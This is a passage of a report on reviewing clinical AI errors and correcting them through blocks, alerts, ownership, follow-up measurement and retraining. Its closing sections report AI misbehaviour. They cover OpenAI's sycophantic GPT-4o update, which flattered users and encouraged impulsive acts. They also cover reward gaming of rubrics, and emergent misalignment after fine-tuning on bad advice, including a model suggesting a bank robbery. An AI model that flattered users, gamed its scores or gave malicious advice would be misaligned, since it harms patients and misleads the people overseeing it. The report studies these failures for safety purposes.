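Some clinicians would rather not mention errors that did no harm. In the Colombian survey, 54 per cent thought that telling patients about errors with no significant effect on their treatment caused unnecessary alarm. This is understandable for a typing error that a nurse corrected within seconds. But in the methotrexate case, the woman still has a bottle at home labelled "daily", so she needs to know about the error for her own safety, even if the pharmacist stopped the new prescription.

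Patients may also be able to correct the information an AI relies on. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a literature review, found that patients wanted clear accountability for AI errors and a way to challenge decisions based on faulty data. They can challenge these decisions only if they know AI was involved. In the Sydney survey, 89 per cent of the junior doctors thought clinicians should tell patients when they use AI.

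Hospitals can't rely on patients to bring up harm. Of the 988 people who reported harm in the British survey, only 31.6 per cent discussed it with the provider that caused it.

### Whether confidential review shelters vendors

Confidentiality could protect vendors and hospitals at the expense of patients. Suppose 50 hospitals each discover the same fault in a drug-dosing tool, discuss it privately and add a local safeguard. The vendor could keep selling the tool without warning anyone, and injured patients might never learn that the fault was well known. The hospitals would also avoid awkward questions about why they bought it.

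The usual justification for confidentiality is also weaker for a vendor than for a clinician. A resident who fears for their career may hide a mistake that nobody else saw. A company can have lawyers, insurance and a contract, and it can keep its logs whether or not its employees feel comfortable speaking at a meeting. Some engineers may speak more openly in private, but that doesn't justify hiding a dangerous defect from other customers.

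One reply is the distinction Mui and colleagues draw between blame and accountability. In the methotrexate case, the group could make the head of pharmacy responsible for adding a check on frequencies by a certain date. It could also set a date for the vendor to explain why the model did not follow its instruction to point out missing information. Neither step requires anyone to decide who was careless.

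The hospital would need to separate what people said from what it learned about the tool. It could keep individual remarks and ratings confidential, and tell other hospitals the tool's version, the conditions that triggered the error and how the vendor responded. The contract with the vendor would have to allow this, since a confidentiality clause could otherwise stop the hospital from warning anyone.

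The reply is less convincing if the vendor refuses to act. The hospital would then need another way to put pressure on the vendor, such as pausing the tool, reporting the fault to a regulator or declining to renew the contract. A review group also can't compensate a poisoned patient, so the hospital should preserve the medical record and the AI logs for any legal claim, even while it keeps the discussion private.

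## Correcting the workplace and checking that the correction worked

The hospital can respond to the methotrexate case without changing the model. It can add automatic checks, redesign the screen, make doctors confirm risky orders, limit what the tool may do, or switch it off. These are better options than an email reminding doctors that patients with arthritis take the drug once a week. The email would be the easiest response, and nobody would object to it, but many doctors would soon forget it.

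### The action hierarchy

Patient safety specialists rank corrective actions by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The usual ranking is the action hierarchy, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs created in 2001 and based on a scheme for preventing accidents at work. The hospital examples in the table come from *RCA2: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, a guide from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement. The last column lists suggested equivalents for an AI tool.

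| Strength | In hospitals generally | For an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubing that fits only the correct connector, one model of drug pump throughout | Software that blocks a dangerous order or refuses certain requests, suspension of the tool |
| Intermediate | Computer alerts for drug interactions, checklists, lighter workloads | Alerts about missing information, a screen that shows the source of each fact |
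| Weaker | Warning labels, double checks, new policies, training | Reminders to verify outputs, an "I have checked this" button, a course on AI errors |

If a competent doctor makes an error in ordinary working conditions, other doctors could make it too. IHI points out that retraining the first doctor does nothing about the others, and that the effect of training everyone wears off as staff leave and memories of the event fade. A block on dangerous orders works even when the doctor is new or exhausted, and it works whichever version of the AI model the vendor is running.

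The strength of a change depends on how the hospital enforces it. Software that refuses any request about methotrexate stops doctors from using the tool for that drug, whereas a memo asking them not to is only a new policy, which is among the weakest actions.

Suspending the tool stops its errors completely, but patients also lose its benefits, and staff need another way to do the work. Joyce and colleagues therefore recommend preparing a substitute workflow before the tool goes into use. Otherwise, managers may hesitate to switch off a dangerous tool because the clinic can't run without it.

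IHI wants every review to produce at least one stronger or intermediate action. It accepts weaker actions as support, or as a stopgap while the hospital prepares a stronger one. This ranking of actions comes from safety engineering, and dangerous industries have relied on the same principles for more than 50 years. That history is a good reason to try the stronger actions first, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular one will work.

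### Why reviews recommend weak actions

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 investigations at a large American teaching hospital between 2001 and 2008. Investigators proposed solutions in 106 of them. The most common were training (20 per cent), changes to a process (19.6 per cent) and reinforcing an existing policy (15.2 per cent). These shares are approximate, because the article gives the total number of solutions as 731 in one place and 499 in another.

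In one case, surgeons left a sponge inside a patient. The team concluded that the hospital's policy on counting sponges was effective and proposed re-emphasising it at staff meetings. Surgeons continued to leave objects inside patients throughout the eight years, even though the hospital investigated every such event. Kellogg and colleagues blame weak solutions, but they had no comparison hospital, so they couldn't rule out that the investigations prevented some events.

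Australian investigations show a similar pattern. In *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018) graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 investigations in Victoria between 2010 and 2015. Eight per cent were strong, 44 per cent medium and 48 per cent weak, and 72 per cent of the investigations produced no strong recommendations.

Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025) then graded 300 investigations from 2022 and 2023 in three Australian states, in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* Only 6 per cent of recommendations were strong, so there is little sign of progress. Nearly every report stated that it had taken a systems approach, yet almost half of the contributing factors concerned the people involved. An international review, *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, found that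 less than 7 per cent of recommendations were strong, so the shortage of strong recommendations isn't limited to Australia.

One explanation that Bowditch and colleagues discuss is that investigators doubt whether managers will carry out ambitious recommendations, or feel unable to recommend changes outside their own organisation. Reviewers of AI failures could easily feel the same way. If they expect the vendor to ignore them, they may settle for telling doctors to be careful.

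To help investigators choose better recommendations, Dutch researchers Bos, van der Laan and colleagues developed the recommendation improvement matrix, described in *Grading recommendations for enhanced patient safety in sentinel event analysis* (2024). To pass the matrix's first filter, a recommendation must be clear, describe the intended change, and explain how that change would make a similar event less likely or less harmful.

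The matrix then sorts the remaining recommendations by whether they act before or after the event, and whether they eliminate the hazard or only control it. Suppose a patient has died from an overdose of a drug. Replacing the drug with a safer one would be in the top category, A. A new prescribing procedure would be in B, because it acts beforehand but leaves the hazard in place. Asking nurses to check patients and give an antidote would be in D, the lowest category, because it only limits the damage.

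Bos and colleagues applied this to 442 recommendations from 115 Dutch reports on serious events around surgery. Only 161 passed the filter. Seventy of those were in category A, or 44 per cent of those that passed and 16 per cent of the total. When seven experts separately graded 16 recommendations, the reliability of their grades was only 0.38, so a hospital shouldn't give much weight to a small difference in grade.

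Training people to use the matrix has had modest results. In *Improved quality of recommendations after sentinel event analysis*, de Feiter, Visser and colleagues (2025) ran a three-hour workshop for 36 people at a conference in Saudi Arabia. Groups wrote recommendations about a real case in which a patient had not properly restarted a blood thinner, then revised them after the training. Three of the eight groups dropped out. In the other five, the share of recommendations that passed the filter rose from 61 per cent (22 of 36) to 83 per cent (19 of 23).

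The groups achieved this mostly by deleting bad recommendations. They wrote no new ones, and the number that passed fell by three. Only four of the 11 recommendations they revised moved to a stronger type of action. de Feiter and colleagues report a p-value of 0.005 for the improvement, but a standard comparison of the two proportions gives about 0.08, which is weak evidence. On a test after the training, participants answered an average of 13 per cent of the questions fully correctly. The filter may help throw out vague recommendations, but people evidently need more than an afternoon to learn to write strong ones.

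### Ranking the fixes for the methotrexate case

Mui and colleagues propose five corrective actions for the methotrexate case. The table grades them by the action hierarchy.

| Proposed action | Strength | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check of methotrexate frequency | Stronger if it blocks the order, intermediate if it only warns | Covers a single drug |
| Extra step to verify the medication list | Intermediate as a checklist, weaker as a written policy | Busy staff may tick it without looking |
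| Warning when outside records for a dangerous drug are incomplete | Intermediate | Could appear very often |
| Pharmacist review of high-risk refills | Intermediate if the pharmacist works out the dose independently, otherwise weaker | Takes pharmacists' time |
| Monitoring of similar refills | No direct protection | Finds errors afterwards |

The first action is the most promising, if it blocks the order. To prevent accidental daily dosing, the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices already advises hospitals, in its *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals*, to make weekly dosing the default for oral methotrexate and to block daily orders until someone verifies that the patient has a suitable cancer diagnosis. Such a block would have stopped the refill whether the mistake came from the records, the doctor or the AI system.

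Pharmacies can add their own safeguard. For example, the American Pharmacists Association's *Targeted medication safety best practices for community pharmacy* recommends that the till prevent a methotrexate sale until a pharmacist has gone over the prescription with the patient or a relative. That conversation could also reveal the old bottle labelled "daily", which a block in the clinic's software would miss.

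All of these dangers were already known. *Trends and variation in unsafe prescribing of methotrexate* reports that a British inquiry made 28 recommendations after a patient died from taking methotrexate daily. A national alert followed in 2006, and the European Medicines Agency later issued new guidance because the errors continued. According to *Implementation status of safety measures to prevent errors with non-oncologic methotrexate*, many of the recommended safeguards are still not widely used. A group reviewing the AI error should therefore ask why the clinic had no block on daily orders.

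### The cost of each new alert

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites research in which doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that doctors also dismiss the alerts that matter. But an override may be sensible, and *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* mentions duplicate messages and known exceptions among the good reasons.

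Suppose doctors approve 10,000 AI-assisted refills a month. In 400 of them the drug history is incomplete, and four of those are dangerous. A warning about incomplete histories would appear 400 times a month, 396 of them for refills that were not dangerous. At 30 seconds each, the warnings would take up about 40 hours of doctors' time a year. If doctors dismissed 90 per cent of them out of habit, the warning would stop a dangerous refill only once every two or three months. A block on daily methotrexate might appear once or twice a month, nearly always for a good reason, but it would not stop dangerous refills of other drugs.

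Doctors seem to take narrower alerts more seriously. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied an alert for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63 per cent. But they overrode 60 per cent of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before. This is discouraging for alerts on refills, because those patients have nearly always taken the drug before.

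A hospital can also remove alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew and redesigned the system, which cut the number of alerts by 75 per cent. Old alerts need maintenance too. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about suicidal thoughts that appeared because depression was on the patient's general problem list, whatever the reason for admission.

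Blocking orders can also keep patients from getting drugs they need. Penn Medicine describes a randomised trial of an almost complete block on prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic from Mui and colleagues' second constructed case. Clinicians abandoned the order after 57.2 per cent of the alerts, compared with 13.5 per cent in the control group. But the university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had gone without one of the drugs when they needed it, although none came to harm. A block therefore needs a quick way to allow legitimate exceptions, as the methotrexate block does for patients with a cancer diagnosis.

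### Who owns each action

IHI advises giving each action to one person, with a deadline and the authority and resources to carry it out. A committee is a poor owner because each member can assume that another is handling the action. Senior managers should approve or reject every action and explain any rejection to the reviewers in writing, so that the reviewers can propose an alternative.

AI tools complicate this because there may be nobody who understands the whole problem. IHI's *AI Monitoring* reports that some organisations share responsibility for each model among a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT specialist. The hospital could have all three monitor the refill tool but make the head of pharmacy alone responsible for getting the methotrexate block installed by the end of the month. Joyce and colleagues add that the hospital must reassign these duties when somebody changes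 jobs, or the action may end up with no owner.

If the refill tool might recommend another daily dose of methotrexate tomorrow, the hospital should stop using it for that drug today, without waiting to assign an owner or hold a meeting.

### When to tell the vendor, regulators and other hospitals

Mui and colleagues want hospitals to define in advance which failures they will escalate, but let each hospital set the threshold. A reasonable rule would be to tell the vendor about any failure that could happen again with its product, even if a local mistake contributed. The methotrexate error would qualify, since other clinics have incomplete records too. If the only fault had been a broken printer in the clinic, the vendor wouldn't need to know.

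The law partly determines when a hospital should report an error to regulators. IHI notes that a 1990 US law requires reports when a medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Many AI tools don't count as devices, so a hospital may have no duty to report a serious error. It could still report voluntarily, particularly if the vendor disputes a dangerous fault or refuses to act on it.

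Other hospitals that run the same version and could encounter the same conditions need a warning, which can go out before the full review is finished. A short notice that the tool has approved daily methotrexate for arthritis would let them check their own safeguards that day.

Some hospitals already pool their results for certain imaging tools. According to Joyce and colleagues, the American College of Radiology automatically collects outcome data from participating organisations, sends each one its own results, and looks for wider trends.

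The hospital should check the vendor's claim that an update fixed the problem by asking what caused the error, which version contains the correction and when each site will receive it. It can then test the new version with the original request. Suppose the old version wrongly recommended a daily dose in six of 20 reruns. If the new version gets 20 out of 20 right, something has almost certainly improved, but the new version could still fail up to about 14 per cent of the time. After 60 correct answers out of 60, that limit would fall to about 5 per cent.

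The reviewers should also vary the request, because the vendor may have corrected only the exact example it received. They could change the patient's age, leave out a different detail, or substitute another drug that patients take weekly.

The hospital can gather further evidence by recording each daily methotrexate order that its own block stops, and whether the order came from an AI recommendation. The number that came from AI recommendations should fall after a successful update. The block should stay in place even then, since a later update could bring the error back.

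### How to tell whether a correction worked

The Joint Commission, the main American hospital accreditor, distinguishes process measures, which confirm that the hospital carried out an action, from outcome measures, which show whether the action had the intended effect (*Guidelines for Development of Strong Corrective Actions*). For the methotrexate block, the process measure could be a test in which someone enters a daily order for a fictional patient in each clinic to confirm that the software stops it. The outcome measure would be the number of patients who still receive methotrexate daily by mistake.

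*After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from ASHRM, an American association of hospital risk managers, recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the final review meeting. It also recommends checking that staff have kept up the change for 12 to 18 months. At the follow-up meeting, reviewers can usually establish only whether the action happened, because most serious failures are too rare to show a trend in two months.

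Even fairly common failures vary a lot by chance. Suppose a unit averages 10 failures a quarter, and that they occur independently at a constant rate. The number in a quarter then follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly *k* failures when the average is 10:

P(*k*) = e⁻¹⁰ × 10ᵏ / *k*!

The probabilities of zero to five failures add up to 0.067, so the unit would have five or fewer failures in about 7 per cent of quarters even if nobody had changed anything. In a hospital with eight such units, there is about a 43 per cent chance that at least one will appear to have halved its failures in any given quarter. If managers pick that unit as their success story, its lower count is very weak evidence that the correction worked.

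The comparison is even weaker if the 10 comes from a single quarter rather than a long-run average. If the failure rate stays constant and two quarters produce 15 failures in total, the second quarter will have five or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. AI failures may also come in bursts, for example after a bad update, which would make misleading quarterly counts more common.

Chance can hide a real improvement too. If a correction prevented 30 per cent of failures, the quarterly average would fall from 10 to seven, but about one quarter in six would still have 10 or more. Comparing longer periods makes both errors less likely. If the long-run average is 40 failures a year, fewer than one year in 2,000 would have 20 or fewer by chance.

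Regression to the mean is another difficulty, because hospitals tend to act after a bad quarter. Suppose the same unit has 16 failures, a count that high being expected by chance in about 5 per cent of quarters, and its managers introduce a checklist. The next quarter will probably have about 10 failures even if the checklist has no effect, and the managers may credit it with a fall of nearly 40 per cent. They can reduce the risk of this mistake by comparing the new figures with those from several earlier quarters, chosen without regard to how bad they were, or from similar units that made no change.

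Better detection can make a unit look worse when it has improved. Suppose a unit has 20 failures a quarter and its staff notice half of them, so it records 10. After case reviews begin, the true number falls to 14, but staff now notice 80 per cent. The unit records about 11 failures and appears slightly worse, although it has prevented six. A hospital that judged the reviews by the number of reports might abandon them even though they were working.

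Judging a random sample of outputs in the same way before and after the correction avoids most of this problem. The hospital should also divide the number of failures by the number of outputs, because a rise from 10 failures to 15 is an improvement if use of the tool has doubled.

### A trial that could test AI case review

A staggered rollout could show whether case review reduces AI failures. For example, 24 hospitals that use the same tool could all go without reviews in the first quarter. Four hospitals, chosen at random, would then start reviews in each of the next six quarters, until all 24 are holding them.

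| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding reviews | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Still waiting | 24 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

Each quarter, an outside panel would check 100 random outputs from every hospital without knowing which hospitals had begun reviews. The researchers would compare hospitals within the same quarter, so an update that reached all of them together wouldn't make the reviews look better or worse. Because the starting order is random, hospitals couldn't choose to start just after a bad quarter, when regression to the mean could look like an effect of the reviews.

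All the hospitals should receive the same monitoring and training from the start, so that the trial can isolate the effect of the reviews, which QUARITE could not do.

If reviews reduced the proportion of outputs that were failures from 4 per cent to 2.5 per cent, the trial would have a better than 85 per cent chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that any differences between hospitals stay constant over time. Detecting a smaller fall, to 3 per cent, would require about 200 outputs per hospital each quarter. The panel would also need clear written criteria to keep false alarms from obscuring the effect.

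The main difficulty is that a successful review may also help hospitals still waiting for theirs. If the first four hospitals found a fault and the vendor corrected it everywhere, failures would fall in both groups and the trial would underestimate the benefit. Withholding a warning about a dangerous fault to protect the trial would be unethical. The researchers could instead record every correction the vendor makes because of a review, and rerun the stored cases on the old and new versions to estimate each one's effect. The comparison between hospitals would then mainly measure the effect of local corrections.

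The trial should also record the staff time. The table estimates it for two kinds of review, in hours per case.

| Task | Conference review | Full investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the case and saving evidence | 1 | 2 |
| Reconstruction, interviews and reruns | 3 | 15 |
| Three independent ratings of 10 minutes each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Meetings | 6 | 26 |
| Following up the actions | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 14.5 | 51.5 |

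The conference figure is based on 12 people discussing the case for half an hour. For the full investigation, IHI suggests a team of four to six people and several meetings of 1.5 to 2 hours, so the table's figure is based on five people and three meetings of 1.75 hours. The other figures, apart from the ratings, are guesses that a trial could replace with measurements. They leave out the time needed to find cases, build the corrections and deal with the vendor.

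At three cases a month, conference reviews would take about 520 hours a year, roughly a third of a full-time job. Inviting six people instead of 12 would save three hours per case. A full investigation takes 51.5 hours, more than three times as long as a conference review, so most hospitals could do one only for the most serious or puzzling failures. But one investigation would not take much more time than the 40 hours a year doctors would spend on the broad warning about incomplete drug histories.

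## Using review findings to train the model

A corrected model helps every clinic that uses it, while a block on daily methotrexate orders protects patients only in the hospitals that install it. Mui and colleagues list retraining as one possible response to a failure but don't propose it for any of their five constructed cases. The full process, from a hospital's review meeting to a retrained model, is still only a proposal, although developers already carry out several of its steps with clinicians they recruit themselves.

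### From one case to a family of cases

Before a case leaves the hospital, someone has to remove whatever could identify the patient. The developer doesn't need the woman's name, her clinic or the date of her visit, and "a woman in her fifties" can replace her exact age. The developer needs the record that lists no dosing frequency and the bottle marked "daily", because they led to the error. The hospital can check the edited case by running it several times on the version of the model that failed. If the model gets it right every time, the editor may have removed a detail that contributed to the error.

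The reviewers then write the answer the model should have given and explain why. Mui and colleagues' answer identifies daily methotrexate as a dangerous error, recommends checking before any refill and warns of poisoning. The explanation would mention that the drug is scheduled weekly and that nothing in the records supports the label. Without that explanation, a developer could misread the correction and teach the model to distrust all pill bottles or query every daily dose.

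To prevent this, the reviewers can build a family of similar cases, including some that look alarming but are fine. In Mui and colleagues' cases, for example, the woman with arthritis also takes folic acid every day, as she should, and a patient with lupus takes prednisone daily. Alendronate, an osteoporosis drug, is useful for a pair of cases because patients take either 10 milligrams a day or 70 milligrams a week.

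| Patient and request | Correct response | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Arthritis, methotrexate 10 mg, no frequency in the records, bottle says "daily" | Withhold the refill, ask how she takes it, confirm the weekly dose | Test |
| Psoriasis, methotrexate 15 mg weekly in the records, patient asks for it daily | Point out the conflict, don't approve daily doses | Training |
| Arthritis, methotrexate 10 mg weekly in the records and on the bottle, blood tests up to date | Refill weekly | Training |
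| Arthritis, folic acid 1 mg daily | Refill daily | Training |
| Cancer, short course of daily methotrexate in a specialist's written plan | Confirm the plan with the cancer team | Training |
| Lupus, long-term prednisone 20 mg daily, no surgery planned | Refill daily | Test |
| Osteoporosis, alendronate 70 mg, bottle says "daily" | Withhold the refill, confirm the weekly dose | Test |
| Osteoporosis, alendronate 10 mg daily | Refill daily | Test |

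A model that refused every daily dose would handle all the dangerous requests correctly but would fail on folic acid, prednisone and the smaller dose of alendronate. The developer should therefore report separate scores for dangerous and harmless requests. A real set would need dozens of variations, which an AI system could draft, but a clinician should check each one.

The test cases need to differ from the training cases in more than wording. If the developer trained the model on the original case with the patient's age changed and then tested it on the original, a correct answer might only show that the model had memorised the case. Both alendronate cases are in the test group, so success on them would suggest that the model had learned to check for weekly drugs in general.

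The test cases become regression tests, which every new version must pass. Because a model's answers vary, the developer has to decide what counts as passing. Suppose there are 200 stored cases and a sound new version has a 1 per cent chance of failing each one. It would pass all 200 only about 13 per cent of the time, so requiring a perfect score would reject most sound versions. The developer could instead run each case 20 times and compare the failures with the previous version's, while still investigating every failure that could kill a patient.

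### Prompts, rubrics, preferences and fine-tuning

A regression test only detects the error. To remove it, the developer can change the model's instructions, reward better answers, train the model on experts' choices between pairs of answers, or train it to reproduce correct answers.

Changing the system prompt is the fastest option and the easiest to undo. A vendor could add an instruction to confirm the frequency of any drug that patients often take weekly. This makes sense in an emergency, or when the rule is short and the model usually follows its instructions. But the model in the methotrexate case already had an instruction to name missing information and didn't follow it, so it might not follow a new instruction either.

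A rubric breaks a good answer down into separate points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes how this works in HealthBench, a collection of medical test conversations from OpenAI. Each rubric has a criterion, a positive or negative number of points, and a note of whether the response met the criterion. For the methotrexate refill, the criteria might be:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
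| Explains that arthritis patients take methotrexate weekly | +5 |
| Asks how the patient has been taking it | +3 |
| Recommends a daily refill | −10 |
| Delays the folic acid without a reason | −3 |

The original output would score −10. An answer that explained the weekly schedule and asked the question, but still recommended the daily refill, would score −2, and a correct answer would score 8.

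The developer can use the scores to test the model or to train it through reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to write high-scoring answers. Rubrics are preferable when many answers would be acceptable. However, a model can learn to raise its score without improving its answers, for example by adding a warning about weekly doses to every answer that mentions methotrexate.

Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same request, each pair labelled with the answer experts prefer. A case review already produces such a pair in the model's recommendation and the reviewers' correction. Preference data suits qualities that experts find easier to recognise than to define, such as how strongly to word a warning. The two answers should differ mainly in the point being corrected, because if the corrected answers are always longer, the model may simply learn to write more.

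Fine-tuning on correct answers is preferable when the model fails on many similar cases despite clear instructions, and experts can supply plenty of varied examples whose answers they agree on. But fine-tuning is more likely than a new instruction to change unrelated behaviour, so a cautious developer would add the regression tests first, then try a new prompt, and train the model only if it still failed.

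Training can teach the model to ask for a missing frequency, but the hospital still has to repair the records transfer that lost it.

### What OpenAI has done with clinicians

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. The clinicians wrote ideal responses, rated the model's answers and advised on what it should do when users showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI defined each problem, measured it, checked its definitions with outside experts, trained the model and changed the product, then measured the problem again.

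Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and compared the new GPT-5 model with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also ran automated tests comparing the new model with an earlier version of GPT-5.

| Topic | Acceptable in automated tests: earlier GPT-5, new GPT-5 | Clinicians' count of undesired responses, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27%, 92% | 39% fewer |
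| Suicide and self-harm | 77%, 91% | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 50%, 97% | 42% fewer |

The two columns use different older models for comparison, so the automated results, which look more impressive, are not directly comparable with the clinicians' ratings. OpenAI also used the same detailed definitions of good behaviour to train the model and to score it automatically, so those scores may partly reflect how well it learned the definitions. The clinicians' ratings are a more independent check, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. All the conversations were deliberately difficult, so neither column measures how often the model fails in ordinary use.

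OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models. This is close to what a hospital would want after a case review, because a failure that experts have studied becomes something the developer checks before each release.

HealthBench is a larger project, for which 262 physicians helped to create 5,000 conversations with 48,562 rubric criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. For part of the collection, physicians also judged whether responses met 34 criteria that other physicians had agreed on. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. Usually only two physicians judged each case.

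Differences in how harsh or lenient the physicians were accounted for 2.4 per cent of the variation in their judgements, and the choice of criterion accounted for 15.8 per cent. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Disagreement was most common, at 30 per cent, over whether a response had sought the context it needed.

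In the methotrexate family, the right answer is often to ask a question, and reviewers may well disagree about when a question is necessary and when it wastes the doctor's time. They could settle this for each type of case before anyone writes training examples, and state exactly what information the model had.

OpenAI released a harder collection, *HealthBench Professional*, in April 2026. Three or more physicians wrote and revised the rubrics for each example in three phases, and OpenAI selected the examples from 15,079 candidates. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's product for clinicians, outscored physicians who had unlimited time and access to the web. OpenAI made both the test and the model, so it has an interest in that result. But it chose examples that were difficult for its own models, which should have made the comparison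 harder for them.

By June 2026, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics and other evaluation criteria. In a separate comparison of 3,500 responses, a panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by other physicians. The model was also less likely to miss warning signs or fail to ask for necessary context.

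If that result holds for other tools, an answer a physician writes from scratch may not be the best training example. Reviewers could instead correct the model's draft and keep whatever was already good, but they would need to guard against automation bias.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

Feedback can also make a model worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

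Before the launch, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. It completed the launch on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

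OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call". It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block future launches over behavioural problems, even if the evidence came from experts' impressions rather than measurements.

A medical tool could go wrong in the same way. A doctor at the end of a long clinic may give a thumbs-up to an instant refill and a thumbs-down to a question about the dosing frequency. If the vendor rewarded the model for pleasing doctors, it would encourage the error in the methotrexate case. A thumbs-down is a good reason to review a case, but the developer should train on the reviewers' verdict rather than the doctor's rating.

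The episode also shows why regression tests have to cover the finished update. A methotrexate correction could pass every test by itself but fail once the developer combines it with a change meant to make the model more agreeable.

The table shows which steps OpenAI has described as its own practice and which are still proposals.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Clinicians write ideal responses and rate the model's answers | OpenAI's practice |
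| Physicians' feedback becomes rubrics | OpenAI's practice |
| The developer retrains the model and measures the same problem again | OpenAI's practice |
| A known failure becomes a standard test for later versions | OpenAI's practice for mental health, announced for sycophancy |
| A hospital's review group turns an incident into a family of cases | Proposal |
| The vendor trains on those cases and reports the results to the hospital | Proposal |

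### How a small set of cases can mislead

Cases from review meetings are few and unusual. A hospital that reviews three cases a month has 36 a year, and most will be failures, whereas nearly all the requests a tool receives are harmless. A model trained mainly on dangerous refills may start to query safe ones. If a tool handled 10,000 refills a month and the training made it query another 2 per cent of the safe ones, doctors would have about 200 more questions to answer, which is a lot of extra work to prevent four dangerous refills.

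The developer can look for this by running the new version on a random sample of recent requests before release. OpenAI did a similar check after adding summaries of earlier warning signs to help ChatGPT recognise dangerous conversations. It compared everyday chats with and without the summaries and found no meaningful difference in users' preferences.

The correct answer doesn't have to be a refusal either. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes "safe completions", a training method that teaches the model to help as far as it safely can, for example by giving a partial answer. For the methotrexate request, the tool could renew the folic acid and prepare a weekly prescription for the doctor to confirm.

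Expert labels can be wrong. If three reviewers each judged 85 per cent of cases correctly and made independent mistakes, their majority verdict would be right about 94 per cent of the time, so a set of 100 training cases would still contain about six wrong answers. Shared misconceptions would add more. Leaving out cases that the reviewers marked as uncertain would probably remove some of the errors, but would leave a smaller set.

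Repeated testing can also make a faulty version look reliable by chance. A version that handles 80 per cent of such requests correctly has only about a 1 per cent chance of getting 20 different test cases right. But if a developer tried 50 versions of that quality, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one got all 20 right would be 44 per cent. The developer might release that version, believing the problem was solved. Hospitals can reduce this risk by keeping some cases secret and replacing them once the developer has seen them.

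Training on a narrow task can also damage a model's other skills, and standard tests may not reveal the damage. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of good and bad medical advice. Every version scored within one percentage point of the original on standard medical multiple-choice tests, but the quality of their answers to ordinary medical questions varied by more than 50 points out of 100.

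### Broad misbehaviour after training on bad advice

The damage can spread well beyond medicine. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure computer code, began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. This is a concern for case review because an archive of AI failures is a collection of bad advice, and someone could train on the bad answers by mistake. A vendor might also train its tool on past answers that doctors had accepted, which would include the methotrexate refill if the doctor had signed it.

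Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer, and trained a separate copy on each kind of answer. They then asked the models 44 questions designed to reveal malicious or unethical behaviour. Only the wrong answers caused misalignment, and every set of them did. When someone needed money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

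Subtly wrong advice had a slightly worse effect than absurd advice. This is a problem for hospitals because the errors doctors miss tend to be plausible.

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and subtly wrong health answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the answers were wrong, compared with 75 per cent for insecure code. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the harmful ones. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with morally questionable characters, and could make GPT-4o more or less misaligned by increasing or decreasing it. This activity rose even when only 5 per cent of the health answers were wrong, a level at which the model's behaviour showed no problem.

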